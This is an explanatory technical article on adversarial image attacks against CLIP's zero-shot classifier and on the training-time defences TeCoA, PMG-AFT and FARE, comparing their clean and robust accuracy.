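# Training-time and test-time adversarial defences for zero-shot vision-language models: TeCoA, FARE and the cost in clean accuracy

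## Zero-shot classification, adversarial images and the two stages of defence

A vision-language model is a neural network that relates images to text. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP can sort images into categories it was never given a labelled training set for. The user types the category names, and the model picks the one that best fits the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. As with nearly all image classifiers, an attacker can change an image's pixels by amounts too small to see and make CLIP pick a wrong name almost every time.

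Defences against such attacks are of two kinds. Training-time defences, of which TeCoA and FARE are the main examples, further train the model's image encoder on attacked images before deployment. Test-time defences leave the model's weights unchanged and alter the image, the prompt or the model's internal representation when a query arrives.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Both turn their inputs into embeddings, which are vectors of numbers, in the same space, so one can measure how close an image is to a sentence. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity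 (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the true pairs and lower that of the roughly one billion mismatched ones.

Classes play no part in this training. To get a classifier out of it, one writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and embeds the prompts. A new image $x$ then goes to the class whose prompt embedding has the largest cosine similarity with the image embedding:

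$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{k} \; \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder and $t_k$ the prompt for class $k$. Changing the list of prompts gives a different classifier with almost no extra computation. Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP, used this way, matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard supervised network, without any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train that network.

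A toy example with three classes shows the arithmetic. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but these invented ones have two. They all have length 1, so the cosine of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The image's embedding is (0.80, 0.60) before the attack, which rotates it by about 21 degrees to (0.96, 0.28).

| Prompt | Prompt embedding | Cosine, unattacked image | Cosine, attacked image |
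|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a cat | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| a photo of a dog | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| a photo of a car | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.00 | −0.35 |

The cat has become a dog. The prompts and both encoders are the same as before; only the image moved.

### What makes an image adversarial

The attacker's task is an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$ with true class $y$, find the change $\delta$ that makes the model's loss as large as possible while no pixel value moves by more than a budget $\epsilon$:

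$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

The loss $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. A softmax over the cosines gives these probabilities. In the toy case, the loss rises from 0.80 to 0.91. CLIP multiplies its cosines by a learned factor before the softmax, and Radford and colleagues capped that factor at 100. With a factor of 100, the same rotation raises the loss from almost zero to 16. The factor never changes which class gets the highest probability, but it matters a lot to an attacker who relies on gradients, as explained below.

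Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 1/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every red, green and blue value by one level. A budget of 4/255 allows changes of up to four levels, so a value of 128 can become anything from 124 to 132. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the attacker can change each one separately. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), who introduced FARE in *Robust CLIP*, judged changes of 2/255 completely imperceptible and thought that a user who paid close attention could notice 4/255.

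Adversarial changes to an image reduce accuracy because they move all the pixels in directions given by the loss gradient, not because of their size alone. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) added random noise of up to 4/255 to ordinary images from 16 datasets, and CLIP's average accuracy barely changed (61.61%, against 61.51% without the noise). An optimised change of only 1/255 reduced it to 2.70%.

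### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to find such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the standard attack. PGD works on CLIP as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Embed the image, compare it with the prompt embeddings and compute the loss for the true class.
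3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value. The weights of the encoder stay fixed.
4. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry, and move each pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
5. Pull back to the edge of the budget any value that has strayed too far from the original, and keep all values within the range of a valid image.
6. Return to step 2, for as many rounds as the attacker can afford.

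In one line, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back in step 5:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

With a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, a pixel value of 128 whose gradient is always positive reaches 132 after four rounds and stays there. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, uses a single round with a step as large as the whole budget.

PGD searches for a perturbation that maximises the loss, but it could in principle get stuck at a local maximum far below the highest one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on small image datasets by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar loss values, so they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that uses only gradients. Their defence, adversarial training, alternates between running the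 attack to maximise the loss and updating the network's weights to minimise it. Adversarial fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a pre-trained encoder.

### APGD and AutoAttack

The conjecture holds only if PGD reliably finds adversarial examples where they exist, and it often failed to. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

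Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget, which are large enough to cross the whole permitted region, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far.

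The trouble with cross-entropy is that its gradient fades when the model is very sure of the right answer. The toy cat shows how. At a factor of 100 the probability of "cat" differs from 1 by about one part in ten million, and at that point rounding can wipe out the gradient and leave PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\text{best wrong score} - \text{score of the true class}}{\text{highest score} - \text{third-highest score}}$$

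The scores are the inputs to the softmax, which for CLIP are the scaled cosines. For the unattacked cat image, the DLR is −0.17, and multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The DLR becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest score.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks. Two use APGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and the other with a version of the DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 changes per image without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The two APGD attacks alone can take about 1,000 gradient steps per image, compared with ten for the "PGD-10" that many CLIP papers report.

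How much a stronger attack lowers measured robust accuracy depends on the defence. Averaged over 43 defended models, the better step-size rule lowered it by only a point or two. Changing the loss and using a variety of attacks mattered far more for the bad cases. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% of images correct under APGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under APGD with DLR. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the published one for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the gap exceeded ten points for 13 of them. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. A 10-step PGD score may therefore be nearly right for an adversarially trained model but far too high for a defence that hides its gradients, and readers can't distinguish the two cases from the score alone.

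### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the undefended model

Defences are evaluated on clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the system classifies correctly with the defence switched on, since a defence that alters every incoming image also alters unattacked ones. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the system still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. It is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might cause more misclassifications. It also depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. In papers on CLIP, the attacker generally has the model's weights, but knows about a test-time defence in only some of them.

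Without any defence the figures are stark.

| Evaluation | Datasets | Attack | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 13 | APGD, two losses | 73.1% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Schlarmann and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | 13 | APGD, two losses | 64.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Xing and colleagues | 16 | PGD, 10 steps | 61.51% | 2.70% | – | 0.09% |

ViT-L/14 is the largest of CLIP's standard image encoders, much larger than ViT-B/32, but its size did not protect it. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests at 2/255, it scored 0.0% on twelve of the thirteen datasets and 0.1% on the other. One of the twelve was STL-10, which has ten everyday classes and on which the encoder gets 99.3% of clean images right. On PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes, random guessing would score 50%, but the attacked encoder scored zero because the attack steered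 it to the wrong answer every time.

Most of the 2.70% in the last row comes from a few easy datasets. At 1/255, Xing and colleagues still found 14.67% of images correctly classified on Caltech101 and 11.0% on STL-10, but only about 1% or less on most other datasets. APGD might have removed much of this remaining accuracy, but the two evaluations also used different datasets, so the gap between 0.3% and 2.70% cannot be attributed to the attacks alone.

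### Why zero-shot robustness is harder

In older work, a network is trained to resist attacks on a fixed set of classes, such as the ten in CIFAR-10, and tested on new images of the same classes. CLIP's users choose their own classes, so a defence for CLIP has to work beyond the classes used in fine-tuning. The defender fine-tunes on one dataset, usually ImageNet or the smaller Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 low-resolution images in 200 classes). The resistance must then carry over to datasets of car models, flowers, textures and satellite photographs that were not used in fine-tuning. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) warns that the model may instead memorise the attack patterns of one dataset.

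Xing and colleagues measured this drop after fine-tuning CLIP with TeCoA on Tiny-ImageNet. Under attack at 1/255, the model's robust accuracy was 48.64% on Tiny-ImageNet and averaged 26.54% over the 16 other datasets. CLIP without fine-tuning has slightly higher clean accuracy on those 16 (61.51%) than on Tiny-ImageNet (57.64%), so harder test sets do not explain the difference. Careful papers therefore distinguish the two kinds of result. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), which presents a later fine-tuning method, labels its own Tiny-ImageNet figure "not a strict zero-shot test".

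Some zero-shot datasets are stricter tests than others. Two of the 13 in the FARE evaluation, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, show ImageNet classes as artworks and drawings. They test whether robustness survives a change of style, which is less demanding than testing it on classes that were not used in fine-tuning.

### From pre-training to the query

The two families of defence step in at different points of a model's life, and they send the bill to different people.

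| Stage | What it changes | Data | Compute | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Both encoders | 400 million image-text pairs | 32 epochs | Once, for the model's developer |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Usually the image encoder | One image dataset, with or without labels | About 0.2% of pre-training | Once, before deployment |
| Test-time defence | The image, prompt or embedding of one query | The query alone | Extra passes through the encoder | At every query |

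The 0.2% figure comes from Schlarmann and colleagues, and a rough calculation gives a similar result. Two epochs over 1.28 million ImageNet images are 0.02% of CLIP's 32 epochs over 400 million pairs, and ten PGD steps plus the weight update multiply the compute per image by about eleven. Fine-tuning requires the ability to change the weights and deploy the new encoder. After that, each query takes the same compute as before, and anyone can download the encoder if its developers publish it, as the FARE team did.

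A test-time defence needs no training images or labels, but it has to run again on every query. Xing and colleagues' method pushes a suspicious image away from its original embedding with two gradient steps, or five when they expected attacks of 4/255. Computing those gradients requires read access to the weights, though the method never changes them. Some other methods need less access. One averages the model's answers over nine flipped and cropped copies of the image, so it only needs to be able to run the encoder nine times. By the same rough count, fine-tuning on ImageNet takes about 28 million forward and backward passes, so a defence that adds two such passes to each query uses the same compute after about 14 million queries. A large service could reach that number within days, though a small one may never reach it.

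Surveys classify these defences slightly differently. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, divide test-time defences into methods that tune prompts for each query and methods that alter only the image or its embedding. Neither group changes the encoder's weights. Fu and Zhang also count methods that learn a robust text prompt in advance as training-time defences, although these methods leave the encoder unchanged.

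TeCoA is supervised, but FARE is not. TeCoA pulls the embedding of an attacked image towards the prompt for its correct class, so it needs labels. FARE pulls the attacked image's embedding towards the one that the original CLIP gives the same image before the attack, which requires neither labels nor the text encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE on ImageNet, a labelled dataset, but they discarded the labels and chose the dataset only to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair. Any collection of images would have worked. Fu and Zhang's survey is therefore wrong to describe training-time defence in general as a supervised update of CLIP on adversarial images, though its own entry on FARE calls the method unsupervised. The same mistake recurs in looser accounts of the field.

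Training-time defences can also use captions instead of class labels. AdvFLYP, a fine-tuning method that *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists among recent work, learns from web images and their captions, much as CLIP did. Whether a training-time defence needs labels depends on its loss, so a defender who has only unlabelled images can still use one.

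## Fine-tuning with class labels: TeCoA and its successors

TeCoA is short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, and most label-based defences for CLIP build on it. *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2023) adapted it from the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. TeCoA trains CLIP's image encoder to match an adversarially perturbed image of a cat to the text embedding of "a photo of a cat", rather than to a numbered class output as in ordinary adversarial training. Most of its successors keep this objective and add terms to the loss, often to recover the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses.

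### The loss

For a list of $K$ classes, TeCoA turns the cosine similarities between an image and the class prompts into probabilities and takes the cross-entropy for the true class $y$:

$$P_k(x) = \frac{\exp\big(\tau\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\tau\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_j))\big)}, \qquad L(x,y) = -\log P_y(x)$$

Here $\tau$ is the factor by which CLIP multiplies its cosines. The attacker's maximisation then sits inside the defender's minimisation:

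$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The outer minimisation trains the image encoder $\phi$ to keep the loss low under the worst permitted change to the image. The text encoder $\psi$ stays frozen, so the prompt embeddings are fixed targets and only the image embeddings change.

The gradient of this loss shows where they move. Write $z$ for the image embedding and $t_k$ for the prompt embeddings, all scaled to length 1. Then the direction that lowers the loss fastest is

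$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \tau\sum_{k} P_k\,(t_y - t_k)$$

Each wrong class contributes a pull away from its own prompt and towards the correct one, in proportion to the probability the model assigns to that wrong class. For the attacked cat of the toy example, with $\tau = 1$, "dog" has a probability of 0.47 and "car" 0.13, so most of the pull is away from "dog". With $\tau = 100$, practically all of it is. Once the correct class is far ahead, the pull fades and the image has almost no further effect on training.

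The formula contains only differences between prompt embeddings. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so these differences span at most 199 directions, while the ViT-B/32 encoder's embeddings have 512 dimensions. The encoder can therefore shift its embeddings along at least 313 other directions without changing the training loss. Prompts about satellite photographs or car models may depend on those directions, so these shifts plausibly contribute to the loss of clean accuracy. The effect would be smaller with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

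### One training step

The following description of a TeCoA run comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who retrained TeCoA as the baseline for their own method in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*.

1. Before training, embed the $K$ class prompts with the frozen text encoder and store them as a matrix with one row per class.
2. Draw a batch of labelled images.
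3. Hold the encoder's weights still and run PGD on every image, raising the loss for its labelled class.
4. Embed the attacked images with the current encoder and multiply the result by the stored matrix. This gives one similarity per image and class, which a softmax turns into probabilities.
5. Average the negative logarithm of the labelled class's probability over the batch.
6. Propagate the gradient of that average back to the weights of the image encoder and take one optimiser step.
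7. Discard the attacked images and return to step 2. The next batch needs fresh attacks, because the encoder has changed.

Labels are used in step 3 to set which class the attack moves the image away from, and in step 5 to set which prompt the encoder is trained to move towards. The class list also matters, because the loss includes only the wrong answers on that list. If a label were wrong, the attack would move the image away from the wrong class, and the update would then train the encoder to associate the image with that class.

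TeCoA uses the unattacked image only as the starting point for the attack. Its loss has no term that constrains the unattacked image's embedding, and nothing keeps the fine-tuned encoder close to the original. Several successors address one or both of these gaps.

TeCoA fine-tuning takes little compute on a small dataset. Wang and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 for ten epochs on Tiny-ImageNet with two RTX 3090 graphics cards. Each TeCoA epoch took 551 seconds, so the run took about an hour and a half. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the training attack used two PGD steps or ten. It was probably two, because an epoch of ordinary fine-tuning took 234 seconds, and ten additional passes per image should have multiplied that by much more than 2.4.

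### Why text, and what the original experiments found

The argument for text targets is that they capture relations between classes, which numbered labels don't. In a 2023 poster, *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, Mao and Yang, who co-wrote TeCoA, argued that adversarial training on numbered labels makes a model robust only on the task it was trained on. They thought the structure of language could help robustness carry over to new tasks. For example, if the training classes include cats but not lynxes, an output layer with one row per class has no row for lynxes. But an encoder that has learned to keep attacked images of cats near the "cat" prompt has probably also learned something about keeping attacked images of lynxes near "lynx", because the two prompts have similar embeddings.

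The target is still a single class. TeCoA's loss penalises an image of a husky as much for scoring well on "wolf" as for scoring equally well on "fire engine". CLIP's pre-training sensibly placed huskies near wolves, but TeCoA's loss has no term that keeps them there.

Mao and colleagues compared different losses and two ways of adapting the model. Full fine-tuning updates the weights of the image encoder, while visual prompt tuning leaves them unchanged and learns extra inputs, such as a fixed pattern of pixel values to add to every image. Full fine-tuning gave the more robust model when the loss included text, but visual prompt tuning did better when it didn't. Text guidance and full fine-tuning therefore seem to work best together, perhaps because full fine-tuning loses more of what CLIP learned in pretraining when nothing connects the encoder to language.

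The main result was an average gain of 31 points in robust accuracy over the original CLIP, across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. ImageNet is not a zero-shot test for a model fine-tuned on it, but as one of sixteen datasets it has little effect on the average. The poster by Mao and Yang reports an average improvement of 24% over 16 datasets on what appears to be the same measure, with no explanation for the difference.

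### TeCoA retrained on Tiny-ImageNet

A gain in robust accuracy means little unless the loss in clean accuracy is also known. Wang and colleagues measured both, including for the variants discussed below. All figures in the table are averages over Tiny-ImageNet and 15 other datasets for ViT-B/32, with training and test budgets of 1/255.

| Encoder | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
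|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.98% | 17.38% | 1.74% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no attack | 54.76% | 13.79% | – | 234 |
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% | 10.33% | 551 |
| TeCoA plus agreement with the frozen model | 58.28% | 28.44% | – | – |
| PMG-AFT | 55.71% | 31.95% | 17.91% | 849 |
| TeCoA, visual prompts only | 28.50% | 18.27% | – | 364 |
| PMG-AFT, visual prompts only | 36.03% | 22.74% | – | 661 |

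TeCoA raised accuracy under PGD attack by 9.58 points but lowered clean accuracy by 12.99 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images, without attacks, lowered clean accuracy by 5.22 points, so the attacked images are not the only cause of the loss. TeCoA's loss varied widely between datasets, with clean accuracy falling from 97.46% to 89.25% on STL-10 and from 50.84% to 18.88% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs.

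The gain of 9.58 points is far smaller than the original 31, and far smaller than the nearly 24 points that Xing and colleagues found after the same kind of retraining on Tiny-ImageNet. Much of the gap between 9.58 and 24 comes from the undefended model. Wang and colleagues' PGD attack left the original CLIP at 17.38%, against 2.70% in Xing and colleagues' tests at the same budget and number of steps. Wang and colleagues' attack must have been weak, because on PCAM, where a strong attack can reduce accuracy to zero, it left undefended CLIP at 51.61%, while AutoAttack left it at 0.16%.

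TeCoA's own accuracy also fell steeply for an adversarially trained network, from 26.96% under PGD to 10.33% under AutoAttack, whereas Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model lost three points. On SUN397, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, TeCoA fell from 19.21% to 0.21%. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this drop, and it would be unwise to rely on any single PGD figure from their paper. The ranking of the three encoders is better evidence, because it is the same under both attacks.

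Sampling error is another limit. Most of the paper's per-dataset accuracies are whole multiples of 1/512, which suggests that many of the tests used about 512 images. The accuracy on a single dataset would then be uncertain by about two points, and the average over sixteen datasets by about half a point. Differences of five or ten points in the averages are too large to be sampling error, but a difference of three points on one dataset could be.

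The visual-prompt results fit Mao and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning works better when the loss uses text. With prompts alone, TeCoA ended less than a percentage point above undefended CLIP under PGD and lost more than half of its clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor figures to the smaller number of trainable parameters. That can't be the only reason, because on Tiny-ImageNet, the training dataset, visual prompts nearly matched full fine-tuning (44.92% clean and 18.55% under attack, against 48.83% and 19.33%). They trailed by more on every other dataset except PCAM. On Stanford Cars, for instance, clean accuracy was 3.32% with visual prompts and 37.89% with full fine-tuning. A pattern learned on one dataset and then added to every image seems to transfer poorly to most other datasets.

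### PMG-AFT: agreement with the original model

Wang and colleagues' own method, PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning), keeps a frozen copy of the original image encoder next to the one in training. Its loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{robust}} + \alpha L_{\text{general}} + \beta L_{\text{clean}}$$

The first is TeCoA's cross-entropy on attacked images. The other two use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. $L_{\text{general}}$ compares the class probabilities that the encoder being trained and the frozen encoder give the same attacked image. $L_{\text{clean}}$ compares the probabilities that the encoder being trained gives the attacked and unattacked versions of an image. The best results came with $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

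$L_{\text{general}}$ pulls the trained encoder's predictions on attacked images towards those of the frozen original CLIP, even though attacks easily fool that model. At the first training step the two encoders are identical and give the same probabilities, so $L_{\text{general}}$ and its gradient are both zero, and only the other loss terms change the encoder. After that, the further the trained encoder's predictions move from the frozen encoder's, the harder $L_{\text{general}}$ pulls them back. The attack targets the encoder in training, so it probably fools the frozen copy less and less as the two diverge. But the frozen copy still makes mistakes on attacked images, and $L_{\text{general}}$ pulls the trained encoder towards those mistakes too.

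The results of adding one term at a time fit this reading. $L_{\text{general}}$ alone raised TeCoA's clean accuracy by 11.29 points, most of the 12.99 that TeCoA had lost, but raised robust accuracy by only 1.48. Adding $L_{\text{clean}}$ then raised robust accuracy by a further 3.60 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.56. A user who expects few attacks might reasonably add only $L_{\text{general}}$.

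With both terms, PMG-AFT beat TeCoA by 8.72 points on clean images, 4.99 under PGD and 7.58 under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues call its clean accuracy comparable to CLIP's, although it is 4.27 points lower. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 instead of Tiny-ImageNet gave a similar lead under PGD, 26.06% against 21.35%.

Most of PMG-AFT's gain over TeCoA under PGD comes from three datasets. It scored 26 points higher on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 12 on EuroSAT, which together account for more than three of the five points in the average gain. The two methods tied on Caltech101 and were within half a point of each other on Flowers102 and Food101. On Tiny-ImageNet, the training set, PMG-AFT did worse, at 14.84% against 19.33%. This is expected if the method works as Wang and colleagues intended, because a model kept close to its pre-trained version fits its training set less tightly.

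They also tried other ways of comparing the fine-tuned encoder with the frozen one, but the KL divergence between class probabilities worked best. When they used the $L_2$ distance between features from the layer before the output, clean accuracy fell to 38.32% and robust accuracy to 22.90%, both lower than for TeCoA without any term tying the two encoders together. This doesn't show that tying features together is a bad idea, because the target was still the frozen encoder's features for the attacked image, which an attack can change greatly. Schlarmann and colleagues also tie embeddings in FARE, but to the original model's embedding of the clean image.

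Constraining the model to stay close to the frozen encoder added 298 seconds to each epoch compared with TeCoA, because every attacked image also has to pass through that encoder. A full run of ten epochs still finished in under two and a half hours. The deployed encoder has the same size and speed as before.

Wang and colleagues also trained and tested both methods on a selection of datasets with matched budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Robust accuracy fell as the budget grew, but it stayed higher for PMG-AFT than for TeCoA. Larger training budgets barely affected clean accuracy, which is surprising because an encoder that must ignore changes of four levels per pixel would probably lose more detail than one that must ignore changes of one. The result needs confirmation on other encoders and datasets.

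### Attention maps and hard examples

TGA-ZSR, a text-guided attention method, also keeps a frozen copy of CLIP, but it compares attention maps. An image encoder such as ViT-B/32 cuts an image into patches, 49 at the usual resolution, and computes an embedding for each. Comparing each patch embedding with the embedding of the prompt for the image's class gives a coarse map of where the evidence for that class lies. An attack distorts this map, so the map for "cat" may highlight a sofa instead of the cat.

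TGA-ZSR adds two terms to the TeCoA loss. To improve robustness, the first pulls the trained encoder's attention map of the attacked image towards the frozen encoder's map of the clean image. The second pulls the trained encoder's map of the clean image towards the same frozen map, to preserve clean accuracy. Unlike PMG-AFT, TGA-ZSR runs the frozen encoder only on clean images, so its target contains none of the attack's distortion. It also uses the label to choose the prompt that the image patches are compared with when computing the maps.

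*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) stays closer to PMG-AFT. Its confidence-aware term weights the KL divergence between clean and adversarial predictions, using both the fine-tuned and the frozen model, so that hard adversarial examples count for more. PMG-AFT weights every image equally, but many attacked images in a batch may already be classified correctly by a safe margin, and training on them improves the encoder little. Giving hard examples more weight is risky because the hardest ones include mislabelled and ambiguous images, which a label-based loss should not try to fit.

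### Changing the text

*Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) introduced LAAT, which adjusts CLIP's prompt embeddings, whereas the methods described so far use them unchanged. Like TeCoA, LAAT uses a text embedding for each class as a fixed anchor for adversarial training. The unadjusted embeddings gave poor results as anchors, which the paper attributes to their high cosine similarity with one another.

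The closer two anchors are, the less an attacker has to rotate an image's embedding to change the answer. Suppose that training has worked perfectly and the embedding lies exactly on its own anchor. The attacker then has to rotate it more than halfway to the nearest other anchor. If the two anchors have a cosine of 0.9, the angle between them is about 26 degrees, and a rotation of about 13 degrees is enough. At a cosine of 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees and the attacker needs 30. LAAT therefore uses an expansion algorithm to push the anchors apart before training, and changes the cross-entropy loss to match. The paper reports significantly better zero-shot robustness than earlier methods.

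Expansion is in tension with the argument for using text. Mao and Yang expected robustness to transfer to new classes because language places related classes near each other, but expansion increases the distances between all classes, including related ones. The more it distorts the original arrangement, the less of CLIP's knowledge about new classes survives. Class names that a user types in later would also have to go through the same expansion, or the images and prompts would no longer match. LAAT's changes to the anchors and the loss are aimed at robustness, and neither keeps the image encoder close to the original CLIP, as PMG-AFT's constraint does.

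*TIMA* (2024), which aims to balance robustness and generalisation, also spreads the text embeddings apart. It analyses the logit margin, which is an image's similarity to the most confusing wrong class minus its similarity to the right one. In the toy example, the attack raises the margin from −0.16 to +0.16, and the prediction changes when the margin becomes positive. *TIMA* examines how this margin changes when a model trained with a small attack budget of 1/255 is tested with a larger one. This test is harder than the matched budgets in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and more realistic, since an attacker has no reason to keep to the training budget. When the classes are further apart, the margin can change more before its sign does.

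Another way to improve the text is to make it more detailed. "A photo of a dog" leaves out the animal's colour, what it is doing and what is behind it. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) presents QT-AFT, which replaces class prompts with detailed captions during adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. The encoder then has to protect more than the features that distinguish ImageNet classes, including some that users' own classes may depend on. QT-AFT needs a caption for every training image, but no class label.

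### Limiting the drift of the embedding

A training loss can also limit how far the image embedding drifts from the original model's, as FARE's does. This is stricter than PMG-AFT's constraint, because two embeddings can differ a great deal and still give the same probabilities for 200 training classes. As explained above, those probabilities depend on at most 199 of the embedding's 512 directions. A limit on the embedding also covers the other directions, including those that matter only for classes outside the training set. But it may block changes that the encoder needs to resist attacks, so choosing how tight to make it means trading clean accuracy against robust accuracy.

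## Fine-tuning without class labels: FARE

FARE, short for fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings, uses such a limit on drift as its whole training objective. It takes the original CLIP's embedding of an unattacked image as the target for every slightly altered version of that image.

### The loss and a training step

Schlarmann and colleagues write $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ for the original image encoder and $\phi$ for the one in training. For each image $x$, the loss is the largest squared distance that an attacker can put between the two embeddings:

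$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The unaltered image ($\delta=0$) is one of the permitted versions, so the worst-case distance is at least as large as the distance for the clean image. A low loss therefore keeps both clean and attacked embeddings close to the original embedding, and FARE needs no separate term for clean accuracy.

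A training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images, with no labels or captions.
2. Pass each unattacked image through the frozen original encoder and store the embedding as its target.
3. Run PGD on each image to push its embedding, as computed by the encoder in training, as far from the target as the budget allows.
4. Embed the attacked images and average their squared distances from the targets.
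5. Propagate the gradient of that average back to the weights of the encoder in training, and take one optimiser step.

When training starts, the two encoders are identical, so the distance at the unaltered image is zero and so is its gradient. The attack in step 3 therefore has to begin from a random point within the budget, because a zero gradient gives it no direction to follow.

Because the targets are image embeddings, FARE needs the text encoder only when a user types class names, and that encoder remains unchanged. If an image's embedding has hardly moved, prompts that were close to the old embedding will also be close to the new one.

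In the toy cat example, the attack moved the image from (0.80, 0.60) to (0.96, 0.28), a squared distance of 0.128. FARE pulls it back towards (0.80, 0.60). TeCoA would pull it towards the "cat" prompt at (0.60, 0.80), and would keep pulling after the image had passed its original position.

FARE also preserves the length of the embedding. TeCoA's loss depends only on cosines, so doubling an embedding's length doesn't change the loss. Zero-shot classification doesn't depend on length either, but models that feed CLIP's embeddings into a language model usually do.

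Schlarmann and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 for two epochs on ImageNet, with ten PGD steps of 1/255 per batch of 128 images. They chose the learning rate in trials on the smaller ViT-B/32, using the same zero-shot datasets on which they later reported results. A rate ten times higher would have lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points and raised robust accuracy at 4/255 by about two points. They used the same settings for TeCoA. This doesn't seem to have put TeCoA at a disadvantage, since their ViT-B/32 version beat the original TeCoA checkpoint by 2.8 points on clean images and matched its robust accuracy at 1/255.

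### What a small drift guarantees

Users of a zero-shot classifier care about cosines with prompts, while FARE controls a distance between image embeddings. Theorem 3.1 of the FARE paper connects the two. For any image $x$ and any text $t$, with $\phi_{\text{FT}}$ for the fine-tuned encoder,

$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\;\le\;\min\!\Big(\tfrac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2},\tfrac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\Big)\,\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2$$

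Suppose the original and fine-tuned image embeddings both have length 10 and lie a distance of 1 apart. The cosine with any text prompt can then change by at most 2/10 × 1 = 0.2. A prompt with a cosine of 0.30 before fine-tuning would end up between 0.10 and 0.50.

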